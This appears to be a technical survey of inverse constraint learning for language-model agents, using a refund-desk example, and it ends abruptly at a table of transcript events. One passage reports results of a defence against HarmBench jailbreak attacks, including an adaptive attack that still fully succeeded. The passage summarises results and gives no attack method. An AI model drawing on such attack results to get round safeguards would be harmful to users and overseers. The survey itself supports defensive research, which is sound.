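# Inferring behavioural constraints for language-model agents from demonstrations and transcripts

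## Constraints, demonstrations and language-model agents

Inverse constraint learning is a family of methods that use records of someone's behaviour to infer which rules they were following. It comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, where researchers test it on mazes, simulated robots and recordings of highway traffic. Organisations that hand office work to AI systems have a similar problem, because the people who did the work followed unwritten rules that the system should follow too.

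At the refund desk of an online shop, for example, operators have three tools: `look_up_order` fetches the details of a purchase, `verify_identity` checks that the customer is the person who made it, and `issue_refund` sends the money back. Operators never issue a refund before they have verified the customer. This rule isn't in any manual, and new staff learn it from colleagues.

Now the shop gives the desk to a language-model agent, a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Each tool call consists of a function name and its arguments, such as `issue_refund(order, amount)`. A trace is the ordered record of the messages, calls and results in one case. The shop has thousands of traces from its human operators, and if it presumes that the operators did the job acceptably, each trace is also a demonstration. Could someone recover the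 verification rule from the traces alone?

### Constraints and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a task by a reward, a number that an agent receives at each step and tries to maximise in total. At the desk, the agent might lose a point for every minute a case takes. A constraint is a limit on the agent's actions that holds no matter how much breaking it would help with the task. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, split most instructions into "do this" and "do not do that". They argue that the first part is often easy to write down, and their method tries to learn the second.

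Treating the rule as a constraint is different from treating it as a large negative reward for refunding an unverified customer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a small example. Two routes lead to a goal. The shorter earns 10, the longer earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer. Something on the shorter route may be off limits, or the route may carry a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces its value to 8.5. Both explanations fit the demonstrations perfectly. If the longer route's reward then falls to 8, an agent that learned the constraint still takes it, while an agent that learned the penalty takes the forbidden route because 8.5 is more than 8. At the desk, the change could be a holiday rush in which identity checks take twice as long.

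The usual formal setting for such rules is the constrained Markov decision process, which Anwar and colleagues take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It has a set of states (how far the case has got), a set of actions (the tool calls), and probabilities for which state follows when the agent takes an action. A reward function $r$ scores each action in its state. A cost function $c$ gives each action in its state a number for how far it breaks the constraint, and a limit $\alpha$ caps the total. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$, a way of choosing actions, that solves

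$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \alpha .$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs of the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The objective is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit.

For the refund desk, let $c$ be 1 when the agent issues a refund to an unverified customer and 0 otherwise. The constraint is hard if the limit $\alpha$ is zero, which rules out such refunds, and soft if $\alpha$ is above zero. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy", which applies to every run if it is hard but only to the average over runs if it is soft.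 With a limit of 0.01 and no discounting, the desk could refund one unverified customer in every hundred cases and still satisfy its constraint. That is unacceptable for identity checks, but it might be fine for a rule about how often to give out goodwill vouchers.

The cost function takes only the current state and action as input. "Verify first" is a rule about the order of events, so the function can express it only if the state records whether verification has happened.

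### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Going backwards, from behaviour to constraint, needs some theory of how the demonstrator behaves. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one on which much of the later work builds. They start from a model of the task that includes the reward and leaves out the unknown constraints, and they ask which constraints, once added, would make the demonstrations most probable. Their demonstrator usually picks the better option and sometimes a worse one. If a trajectory $\xi$ (the sequence of states and actions in one run) obeys the constraint set $C$, its probability is

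$$P(\xi \mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

and if it breaks $C$ its probability is zero. Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the run, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the runs that $C$ allows, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

Try this on the desk. Say that a look-up costs 1, a refund costs 1 and an identity check costs 2, and that the refund tool works only on an order the operator has already looked up. The short route, look up and refund, has reward −2. The long route, with the check in between, has reward −4. If these are the only two routes, an operator under no constraint takes the long one with probability

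$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-2}+e^{-4}}=\frac{0.018}{0.135+0.018}\approx 0.119 .$$

Three long routes in a row then have probability 0.119³, or about 0.0017. If the short route is forbidden, only the long one remains, so three in a row have probability 1. The constraint makes the record about 590 times more probable.

The rewards of the demonstrated runs are the same with and without the constraint, so the constraint changes their probability only through $Z$. Scobee and Sastry therefore choose the constraint that removes the most probability from the unconstrained model without removing any demonstrated run. A ban on unverified refunds removes 0.881. A ban on identity checks is excluded because it contradicts every demonstration. A ban on something that operators would hardly ever do anyway removes almost nothing, so the method is unlikely to select it, even if the ban is real. This happened in their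 test on a nine-by-nine grid, which an agent crosses from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified constraints that were truly there, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move. In a real log, therefore, one has to count the opportunities to break a rule as well as the breaches.

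How strongly the three traces support the constraint depends on what we assume about the operator. The full formula multiplies the reward by a parameter $\beta$ for how closely the operator pursues it, and the sum above used $\beta=1$. If $\beta=0$, the operator picks routes at random, and forbidding the short route makes the same three traces only eight times as likely. If $\beta=2$, forbidding it makes them about 170,000 times as likely.

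Scobee and Sastry also tested their algorithm on walks by sixteen volunteers around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. They first fitted a reward function to walks across the same floor without the obstacle, a sensible approach wherever records exist from before a rule was introduced. The algorithm found the obstacle but also marked three free squares as blocked.

A more serious limitation is that every demonstration must respect the constraint. A single unverified refund among ten thousand traces gives the true rule a likelihood of zero, so the search returns a weaker constraint. Scobee and Sastry identify this as a problem to fix. The soft constraints of Gaurav and colleagues are one way to do so, because they only have to hold on average and therefore allow occasional violations.

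### The alternating algorithm

Scobee and Sastry's procedure scores every state and action one by one, which suits a small grid. For larger problems researchers use a loop. In the version of Gaurav and colleagues it runs as follows:

1. Solve the task under the current constraint, that is, find the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost stays within the limit. In the first round there is in effect no constraint.
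2. Compare what this policy does with the demonstrations.
3. Adjust the cost function so that the policies found so far become as costly as possible while the demonstrations stay within the limit. Then return to step 1, and stop when the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

At the refund desk, the first policy looks up the order and issues the refund without verifying. No operator did that, so the adjustment penalizes refunding in the state "looked up, not verified". The next policy verifies first, as the operators do, and the loop ends with the right rule after one correction.

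The algorithm can also end with a wrong constraint. Suppose the state records only how many calls the agent has made. The first adjustment then bans a refund as the second call. The next policy looks the order up twice and issues the refund on the third call, for a reward of −3, which is still higher than −4. The algorithm cannot ban refunds on the third call, because the operators make theirs then, so it bans the second look-up. Now the policy verifies, its behaviour matches the demonstrations, and the loop stops. But the algorithm has learned "never look an order up twice", which fails when a customer asks about two orders.

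The guarantees in this literature cover the learner's behaviour, not recovery of the rule. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised form of their loop converges to a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert, provided that only one policy reaches the expert's reward. (Their practical algorithm simplifies a step and loses the guarantee, though it still converged in their experiments.) In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that their learner ends up about as safe as the expert and earns at least as much reward, with an error that shrinks over successive rounds. They call exact recovery of the constraint "a red herring on realistic problems", and they may be right for a robot that only has to act safely. But a shop that wants to read the rule, check it with a manager and apply it to cases its operators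 never met needs more than matching behaviour.

### What the method relies on

The first requirement is a known reward because, as Gaurav and colleagues note, it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or both. Suppose that the refund operators earn a bonus worth 3 points for each verified customer. The long route is then worth −1 and the short one −2, so an unconstrained operator takes the long route with probability 0.73, and takes it three times in a row with probability 0.39. Forbidding the short route now improves the likelihood of the same traces by a factor of only 2.6, compared with 590 without the bonus, so the traces are much weaker evidence of a constraint.

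Researchers have tried to infer reward and constraint together, but Liu and colleagues point out that infinitely many pairs can explain the same demonstrations unless one restricts the form of each. Recent work still mostly takes the reward as given. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) do so in the main setting of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) assumes that the learner can observe rewards but not costs.

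Second, someone must be able to list the states or describe them compactly. Anwar and colleagues removed the need for a list by training a neural network to estimate whether any given state-action pair is allowed. This let them work with the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state is 113 numbers. But the simulator supplies those numbers, and they contain everything the constraint depends on. A customer's message does not come in that form, which is the first obstacle to applying the method to text.

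Third, the learner must solve the task repeatedly, because each round of the loop needs a new best policy. This usually takes a simulator and a lot of computing. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, stopped at about 200 tasks for a toy car avoiding one round obstacle, because each task required training a full reinforcement-learning model. Zhang and colleagues avoid the repeated exploration. They use the demonstrations to learn a local model of how the system moves, then use that model to generate nearby variants of each demonstration that would have earned more reward. Because the expert didn't choose these variants, they serve as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour, and nobody has to break a rule to collect them. The method requires derivatives of the reward and of the learned model, which make sense for positions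 and speeds but have no obvious counterpart for a choice between two tools.

The inferred constraint also depends on a fourth, less obvious factor, the demonstrator's circumstances. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the method recovers the states from which failure has become inevitable, a larger set than the failures themselves. A driver who avoids trees also avoids being one metre from a tree at full speed, so an observer cannot tell from the demonstrations which of the two is forbidden. In their experiment, the learned forbidden zone around the same obstacle was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one. Applied to the agile car, the sluggish car's constraint would rule out places where the agile car could drive safely. A refund desk could have the same problem. If its software pays out automatically once an operator marks a case "approved", the traces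 will support a ban on approving unverified customers. In software where an approval can still be undone, that ban would be stricter than the rule the operators were following.

Randomness is less of a difficulty. Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when each action has a predictable result, but McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) extended the approach to systems with random outcomes in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*.

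### The degenerate answer and demonstrations of several tasks

If any set of bans is allowed, maximum likelihood always selects the one that forbids everything the expert did not do, because each additional ban that the demonstrations do not violate shrinks $Z$ and raises the likelihood. At the desk, the resulting rule would permit only looking up the order, verifying the customer and issuing the refund, in that order. An operator who verified the customer before looking up the order would break this rule.

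Scobee and Sastry list several remedies, including considering only a short library of plausible constraints and penalising each extra constraint. Their own method adds constraints one at a time, starting with the most useful, and stops when the next one no longer brings the model's predictions noticeably closer to the demonstrations. How early to stop is a matter of judgement. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a stopping rule that allowed constraints offering very little improvement, their model fitted the data closely, but many of its constraints were false.

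Over-constraint is hard to notice on the task that produced the demonstrations, and counting violations alone doesn't reveal it. Anwar and colleagues compared their method, which includes a penalty on the amount it forbids, with an adapted imitation-learning method. The two did equally well on the original robots. The researchers then transferred the constraints learned from the Ant robot to two others, a simple moving point and an Ant with two disabled legs. The imitation-based constraint produced no violations, but robots under it received less reward than robots trained with no constraint, because it forbade too much.

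Kim and colleagues attack the problem through the data. A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up, so they collect demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards and share one constraint. The loop stays the same except that each round solves all $K$ tasks and then looks for a single cost function that separates learners from experts across the whole set:

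$$\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi_k^{E},c)\Big],$$

where $J(\pi,c)$ is the total expected cost of a policy, $\pi_k$ is the learner's policy on task $k$ and $\pi_k^{E}$ is the expert's. (The full version adds a term that keeps the constraint from swinging wildly between rounds.) If the expert on any task does a thing, it can no longer carry a cost. One task's demonstrations thus clear behaviour that another task's demonstrations had left under suspicion.

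Their test was a maze with ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. The Ant could pass through walls but was penalised for it, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. On a ten-by-ten map of the result, the constraint learned from a single task blocked 15 of the 64 open cells, enough to make more than half of the tasks impossible. Ten constraints learned separately blocked 16 open cells when averaged, and 33 when a cell counted as blocked if any of the ten blocked it. The constraint learned from all ten tasks together included every wall and blocked no open cells. Pooling the demonstrations before learning works better than combining finished constraints because each separately learned constraint already blocks cells that its own task didn't need.

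For the refund desk, one extra task is telling a customer where a parcel is. The operator looks up the order without verifying the customer's identity, which shows that a look-up alone is harmless. Another is confirming a caller's identity before transferring the call to another department, which shows that an identity check doesn't require an order look-up. Operators never pay an unverified customer in either task, so a ban on doing so is still consistent with the demonstrations.

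To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must reduce the expert's reward on every task. Even a desk whose state is three yes-or-no markers (looked up, verified, refunded) has eight states, so with three tools it would require 24 policies. They consider this too demanding. Their weaker result assumes that future tasks come from the same source as the observed ones, and guarantees only that the learner will be nearly as safe and effective as the experts on average. The number of tasks it requires grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints, but quadratically with the length of a run.

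Adding more tasks also doesn't help the learner tell a rule from a habit that appears in every task. If operators start every kind of case by looking up the customer's last order, the pooled traces contain no example showing that a case may start another way, and the learner may mistake the habit for a rule.

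## Applying inverse constraint learning to text and tool calls

In the refund example, a case had a handful of states and the operator had three actions. Real traces are conversations, in which the state is everything written so far and the action is a piece of text or a tool call. Liu and colleagues list constraint inference for language models among the open questions of their field. They note that current work first learns a cost from people's preferences between answers, then trains the model to keep that cost low. They suggest inferring the constraints directly from observed data instead, but report no experiment. The method's three main requirements are a compact set of states, a known reward, and a way to solve the task repeatedly, and text makes each of them harder to meet.

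### States, rewards and repeated solving

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the text with that token added. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", only one state can follow, so the model's own writing needs no simulator. For an agent at a refund desk, however, the text also includes customers' replies and tool results, which can't be computed in advance.

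Text has so many possible states that almost no conversation occurs twice. Sun and van der Schaar put the number of possible actions at about a million and the number of positions in a board game at about $10^{100}$. With a million choices per token, a 17-token message has $10^{102}$ possible versions.

In the earlier refund example, the factor of about 590 came from three traces that passed through the same state. Evidence can't accumulate this way if each conversation is its own state. Each trace then supports a ban only in its own conversation, by a factor of 1/0.119, or about 8. Ten thousand traces would support ten thousand separate bans, none of which would cover the next customer, who will word the request differently.

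The reward is also missing. Unlike a game, a support conversation has no score, and Sun and van der Schaar conclude that one has to learn the reward from data. Even the penalty for length has to be chosen, since without discounting, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 300. Constraint inference is sensitive to such choices, as the example of the bonus for verified customers showed, and a log doesn't record how much effort a check took.

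The third requirement, finding the best policy under the current constraint, now takes a lot of compute because it means fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on simulated customers in every round. Adding the current constraint to the model's instructions and running it again without further training would take less compute. But the algorithm learns by comparing the demonstrators with an agent that pursues the reward as far as the constraint allows, and an off-the-shelf model may not behave like that. If the model already verifies customers because it is generally cautious, it matches the operators in the first round, and the loop stops without learning a rule that the shop could apply to its next agent.

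### Tokens, messages or tool calls

The severity of these problems depends partly on what counts as one action. A token is a natural choice because the model generates text one token at a time, but a violation rarely sits in a single token. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, have labels only for whole answers, so in one experiment they mark every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including the harmless ones.

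Counting steps in tokens also makes runs very long. In Kim, Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for pooled tasks, the number of tasks required grows with the square of the run's length. A case with three tool calls might contain 1,500 tokens, so counting tokens instead of tool calls would multiply the number of tasks required by 250,000. The guarantee describes a worst case, but it is still a reason to prefer counting tool calls.

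A whole message is a more natural unit for people to judge, but using it does little to solve the state problem because two messages with the same meaning still count as different actions.

Tool calls are the most convenient unit. The desk has three function names, and `verify_identity` is the same event however the customer asked for the refund. The arguments are structured, so a program can compare a refund's amount with the order's price. But tool calls omit anything the agent does only in words. An operator who promises a refund in the chat before checking who the customer is may have broken a rule, and the list of calls will look normal.

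### A grid described in text

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, come close to what Liu and colleagues propose, except that they start from runs already sorted into good and bad. A bad run could be a text adventure in which the player drinks poison. They write $\tau^+$ for a good run and $\tau^-$ for a bad one, and propose to learn a reward $R$ and several costs $C_k$, each with a limit $H_k$, by maximising

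$$\sum_{\tau^+}\log P(\tau^+)\;-\;\sum_{\tau^-}\log P(\tau^-)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C_k(s_t,a_t)\Big]-H_k\Big)^2 .$$

The first term makes good runs probable and the second makes bad runs improbable. The third, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the expected cost of the resulting policy near its limit. The two probabilities have different forms:

$$P(\tau^+)\propto e^{\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)},\qquad P(\tau^-)\propto e^{\sum_t\gamma^t\left[R(s_t,a_t)-\sum_k\alpha_k C_k(s_t,a_t)\right]},$$

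where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each cost.

The costs appear only in the probability of the bad runs, so raising the cost of a harmless step that good and bad runs share makes the bad runs less probable without lowering the probability of the good ones. The first two terms therefore don't prevent harmless steps from being given high costs. The third term squares the difference from the limit, so it penalises a policy for staying below the limit as much as for exceeding it by the same amount, which is odd for a limit.

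The experiment uses a simpler procedure. An agent crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite corner, reading sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)" and answering "go north", "go south", "go east" or "go west". One cell is dangerous, and after 100 rounds of training a second becomes dangerous, as if a fire had spread. The researchers supply the reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the agent only has to learn the cost.

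That cost is a table that estimates, for each of the four moves in each of the 25 rooms, the probability that the move breaks the constraint. Each step in a good run pushes its entry towards 0, and each step in a bad run pushes its entry towards 1. In a table trained on 100 good and 50 bad refund cases that all include an order look-up, the entry for the look-up would settle near 0.33, although looking up an order never broke a rule. The same effect may explain why Chua and colleagues found slightly raised values for some safe moves in their grid.

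They compared the learned table with no constraint and with a hand-coded table that assigns 0.99 to every move into danger and 0.01 to every other move. They repeated the comparison with DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned for about ten hours on a single data-centre chip. The results are averages over ten trials. Success means reaching the goal within 50 steps without entering a danger cell, and an agent can commit several violations in one episode.

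| Agent and constraint | Violations per episode, before → after the change | Success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, learned | 0.83 → 1.52 | 0.21 → 0.23 |
| Simple agent, none | 1.76 → 2.59 | 0.16 → 0.19 |
| Simple agent, hand-coded | 1.10 → 1.86 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| DistilBERT, learned | 0 → 0 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| DistilBERT, none | 1.34 → 2.18 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
| DistilBERT, hand-coded | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

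The learned constraint reduced the simple agent's violations compared with no constraint. Its apparent lead over the hand-coded constraint (1.52 against 1.86) is smaller than the standard deviations across trials (0.67 and 0.93). The hand-coded constraint is the correct one, and several shortest paths avoid both danger cells, so a competent agent under it would succeed every time. Chua and colleagues attribute the poor results to their simplified training algorithm. The simple agent's results are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the learned constraint.

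DistilBERT is more informative because it does well with the correct, hand-coded constraint, reaching the goal in nine tenths of episodes. With the learned constraint it never entered a danger cell, but it reached the goal in only a fifth of episodes. The lack of violations doesn't show that the learned constraint is right, because an agent that wanders around a safe corner also commits none. The low success rate looks like the over-constraint that Anwar and colleagues found in their robots, although the experiment can't rule out a failure of training.

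The agent learned a table of a hundred numbers, not a constraint in natural language as the paper's title suggests, and the text only restated coordinates. The experiment also kept all three requirements: the states were few enough to list, the researchers supplied the reward, and they retrained the agent on the task under the learned cost. It added a fourth requirement, that someone know where the danger was in order to sort the runs. After the second danger cell appeared, the researchers supplied new runs sorted by the new map, so the agent adapted to new labels. The experiment doesn't test whether a learned constraint carries over to a changed environment without new labels.

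### Linear limits on a model's internal features

A table with one cost per state can't cover conversations that nobody has had yet. The learning algorithm can instead search a small family of constraints, each described by relatively few numbers or symbols. A small family also makes it harder for the algorithm to forbid everything the demonstrators did not do.

Chen and colleagues use linear limits, building on a 2024 result by David Lindner and colleagues about demonstrators who pursue different, unknown rewards under the same constraints. If each constraint limits a weighted sum of features, such as the number of goodwill vouchers per case, then any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. For example, if one operator averages 0.1 vouchers per case and another 0.3, and both are within the limit, then an average of 0.2 is too. An observer can therefore mark out a safe region without knowing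 any demonstrator's reward.

For a language model, the features can be the activations, the thousands of numbers that one of its layers computes while processing text. Related texts tend to produce related activations, so a limit on them can apply to a sentence that nobody has written before. Let $f(x)$ be the features of text $x$ after one further learned layer. The text counts as safe if

$$\phi_k^{\top} f(x)\le \xi_k \quad\text{for every } k=1,\dots,K .$$

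Each inequality sets a flat boundary in the space of features, and the safe region is the set of points that satisfy all $K$ inequalities. Lindner and colleagues find this region from safe examples alone, but their method takes far too much computing with thousands of features. Chen and colleagues therefore train on texts labelled safe or unsafe, aiming for safe texts to satisfy all the inequalities and unsafe texts to violate at least one.

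To apply the constraint, the method checks the activations before the model produces each token. If an inequality fails, the method looks for the smallest change to the activations that brings them back into the safe region, and the model continues from the changed activations. The model's parameters don't change, so it doesn't need retraining.

They tested this on three small open models with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and of attacks designed to make models comply. For each model, they trained on examples from the three most effective attacks and tested on nine, including one from a separate benchmark. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Almost all of the remaining successful attacks on Qwen2 came from one method that adapts to its target, which still succeeded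 every time. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, changed by no more than 0.1 points.

Those exam scores make the learned region look more precise than it is. When the researchers used the same boundaries to block text instead of steering it, replacing each flagged token with "Sorry", Ministral's exam score dropped from 63.4% to 28.5%. The boundaries were evidently flagging many harmless answers, which gentle steering had hidden. The difference matters for a tool call such as a refund, which can only be allowed or blocked.

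Accuracy on labelled examples was also a poor guide to how well a constraint worked in use. On Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural-network classifier separated safe from unsafe text with 97% accuracy, compared with 91% for the linear limits. But when Chen and colleagues used the classifier to steer the model, one attack still succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 30% on the undefended model and 0.4% under the linear limits.

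To see what each boundary responds to, they trained on BeaverTails, a set of 330,000 sentences labelled with 14 categories of harm. Although the training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", some boundaries specialised, one in kidnapping, another in sexual content and a third in bullying. A person can get a rough idea of a boundary's subject from this, but not a rule precise enough to check with a manager.

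This approach works without listing states, knowing the reward or solving the task repeatedly, but it needs access to the model's activations and, above all, examples of unsafe behaviour. Transcripts from a refund desk whose operators all follow the rule contain no such examples. It is also unclear whether such limits could capture "verify first". Harmful content is visible in the text itself, but `issue_refund` is the same call before and after verification, so whether it is acceptable depends only on the history.

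### Temporal-logic formulas

Temporal logic is a language for rules about the order of events. It combines simple tests with operators such as "always", "eventually", "until" and "release". The desk's rule is

$$\text{verified}\;\;\mathcal{R}\;\;\lnot\,\text{refund},$$

in words "verification releases the ban on refunds". The ban holds up to and including the moment of verification, and holds for the whole case if verification never comes.

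Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, infer such formulas for robots. They build on the multi-task method of Kim, Swamy and colleagues and keep its alternation between learning a constraint and solving the task under it. A genetic search supplies the constraint. It starts with simple formulas and produces new ones by exchanging parts between them or by inserting, replacing or removing operators. The score of a formula $\varphi$ is

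$$F(\varphi)=\big(\text{share of the learner's runs that violate }\varphi\big)\times\mathbf{1}\big[\text{every demonstration satisfies }\varphi\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A penalty on length favours short formulas. The learner then looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the best formula, its new runs join the collection, and the search resumes.

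A rule about order needs a state that records the relevant history. Cho and colleagues therefore translate the formula into a small automaton, which moves between a few conditions as events occur, and add its current condition to the state. For the refund rule, the automaton would record whether verification has happened. A person no longer has to decide in advance which part of the history matters, as long as the record contains the underlying events.

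The method learned from 20 demonstrations in two navigation tasks and from 100 in each of two manipulation tasks. In one navigation task, the true rule required the robot to stay more than 0.2 units from red areas at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue areas until it came within 0.08 of a green one. The learned formula in the published example was nearly the same, with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

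Cho and colleagues then generated runs that fully obeyed each example formula and checked them against the true rule. In this first task, 1.3% of the runs broke the rule. In the second, where the robot had to visit red, green and blue areas in that order, 18.5% did. The rate was 0% for wiping a surface and 11.2% for inserting a peg into a shallow hole. A short, readable formula that is consistent with every demonstration can therefore still permit violations.

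Even a good formula does not guarantee that an agent will comply. When the researchers trained robots under the learned formulas in new environments, 63% of peg-insertion runs violated the true rule, mostly by tiny amounts. They attribute this partly to the training algorithm, which treats the formula as a soft constraint and trades some compliance for reward. Methods that learn a cost for each state and action did much worse, with violation rates above 85% in the new environments, because they can't represent order.

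Of the compact families, this one has the most suitable form for a refund desk, because it needs no labelled violations and returns a rule that a manager could read. But it only partly relaxes the first requirement. The researchers gave the learner measurements related to the true rules, such as the distance to the nearest red area, and the search only had to combine them. In a conversation, someone first has to turn the text into events such as "verified". The method also keeps two of the hardest requirements: the reward must be known, and the learner must solve the task in every round. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, a single unverified refund among the demonstrations reduces the correct formula's score to zero.

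### Programs written by a language model

A program can express anything a formula can and can also work with text, but the space of possible programs is too large to search efficiently by random changes. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward by having a language model write the programs. The model sees expert runs and runs by an untrained agent, and writes several Python functions that should score the expert's states higher. The researchers test each function on the data, then show the model the code and the states it scored wrongly, and ask for an improved version. The better a function does on the data, the more likely it is to be the basis for the next round.

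If necessary, they also train an agent on the best function and add its runs to the negative examples. This closely resembles the alternating algorithm of inverse constraint learning, except that a language model replaces the numerical update.

In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball", eight expert runs per task were enough to infer functions that perfectly separated expert from non-expert states on new data. Agents trained on these functions mostly did as well as agents trained on the true reward. On a task that involved opening two doors, both succeeded every time, while a standard imitation method with 2,000 expert runs succeeded 37% of the time. In case the language model had seen published solutions, Sapora and colleagues also invented three new levels. On one of the two they report in detail, agents succeeded 9% of the time with either reward. On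 the other, agents succeeded 35% of the time with the inferred reward and 79% with the true one.

Their phone experiment is closer to office work. The state is the structured text that describes an Android screen, and the tasks are setting a timer and starting or pausing a stopwatch. With 8 to 12 expert runs per task, the inferred functions again separated the examples perfectly. However, the roughly 800 negative runs came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar, so a function could reject many of them just by recognising the clock app.

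The main obstacle to using this method for constraints is choosing the negative examples. An untrained agent fails because it is incompetent, but discovering a prohibition requires runs that complete the task well in a way the experts avoided, such as giving a quick refund without verification. An adaptation, which Sapora and colleagues did not try, could ask the language model for a cost function over the whole trace and use runs from an agent that pursues only speed as negative examples.

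Their method does not need a known reward, and the code works on new states without anyone listing them. The method has trouble when a state consists of many raw numbers, such as those of a simulated humanoid robot. It still requires solving the task repeatedly when the first set of runs is not enough. In the robot tasks, the researchers collected new runs from a trained agent ten times, and finding each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model. In the BabyAI and phone tasks, they found the reward from the initial runs before training an agent.

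### Several flawed demonstrators

All the methods that learn from demonstrations alone assume that the demonstrators are good at the task. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop this assumption, again for rewards rather than constraints. They ask for a declared bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible behaviour. They then keep every reward function $r$ that is consistent with all the bounds:

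$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_k,r)\le \epsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is the total expected reward of policy $\pi$, and $\pi_k$ is the demonstrator's policy. Each demonstrator can only rule rewards out, so the set shrinks or stays the same as more join. To pick one reward from the set, the researchers choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline known to be worse, such as the language model before fine-tuning.

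Their test with a language model uses arithmetic problems that take one to five tool calls. The tools are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, and a correct answer lists the calls in order. Each of five artificial demonstrators uses one tool correctly and replaces calls to the other four with wrong ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers using these demonstrations. They measured how often it scored the correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call.

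It did so 70% of the time on average with their method, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. A standard method that fits a reward to the pooled demonstrations reached only 32%, below the 50% that a scorer gets by treating all answers alike. The standard method gives high reward to whatever occurs often, and wrong calls occur often in these data. The same could happen at a refund desk where most operators share a bad habit but each handles some part of the job well.

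This approach infers the reward instead of requiring it, and uses a neural network instead of a list of states. It also learns from stored runs without solving the task in every round. But it produces a score for good tool use, not a limit that holds regardless of the benefit. It also newly requires bounds on how good the operators are. If a shop overstates its operators' skill, the bounds may exclude the true reward, and if it is too cautious, almost any reward remains possible. When the bounds are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. The shop would then need some cases where it already knows what the operator should have done.

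## When an action missing from the logs is evidence of a prohibition

A shop's logs may show thousands of refunds but none to an unverified customer. In the likelihood methods described earlier, that absence is evidence of a rule only if operators who were free to skip verification would sometimes have done so. To apply this to real logs, an analyst has to turn conversations into events that a program can count, then estimate how often operators could have skipped verification but didn't.

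### From a transcript to events

In one chat at the refund desk, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The operator, Dana, asks for the order number and looks up order 5512, a kettle for £40. She asks for the postcode and email address on the account and runs the identity check, and both match. Then she refunds the £40 and explains that she can approve it herself because it is under £50.

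Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, describe a guardrail (software that allows or refuses an agent's actions) that stores each action as a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. A shorter record is enough for Dana's chat, as long as it also lists what has already happened in the case:

| Who | Action | Data | Authorisation | Earlier steps |
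|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | asks for a refund | order 5512, broken kettle | unknown | none |
| Dana | `look_up_order` | order 5512, £40 | refund-desk role | request |
| Dana | `verify_identity` | postcode and email, both match | refund-desk role | request, look-up |
| Dana | `issue_refund` | order 5512, £40 | may refund up to £50 alone | request, look-up, successful check |
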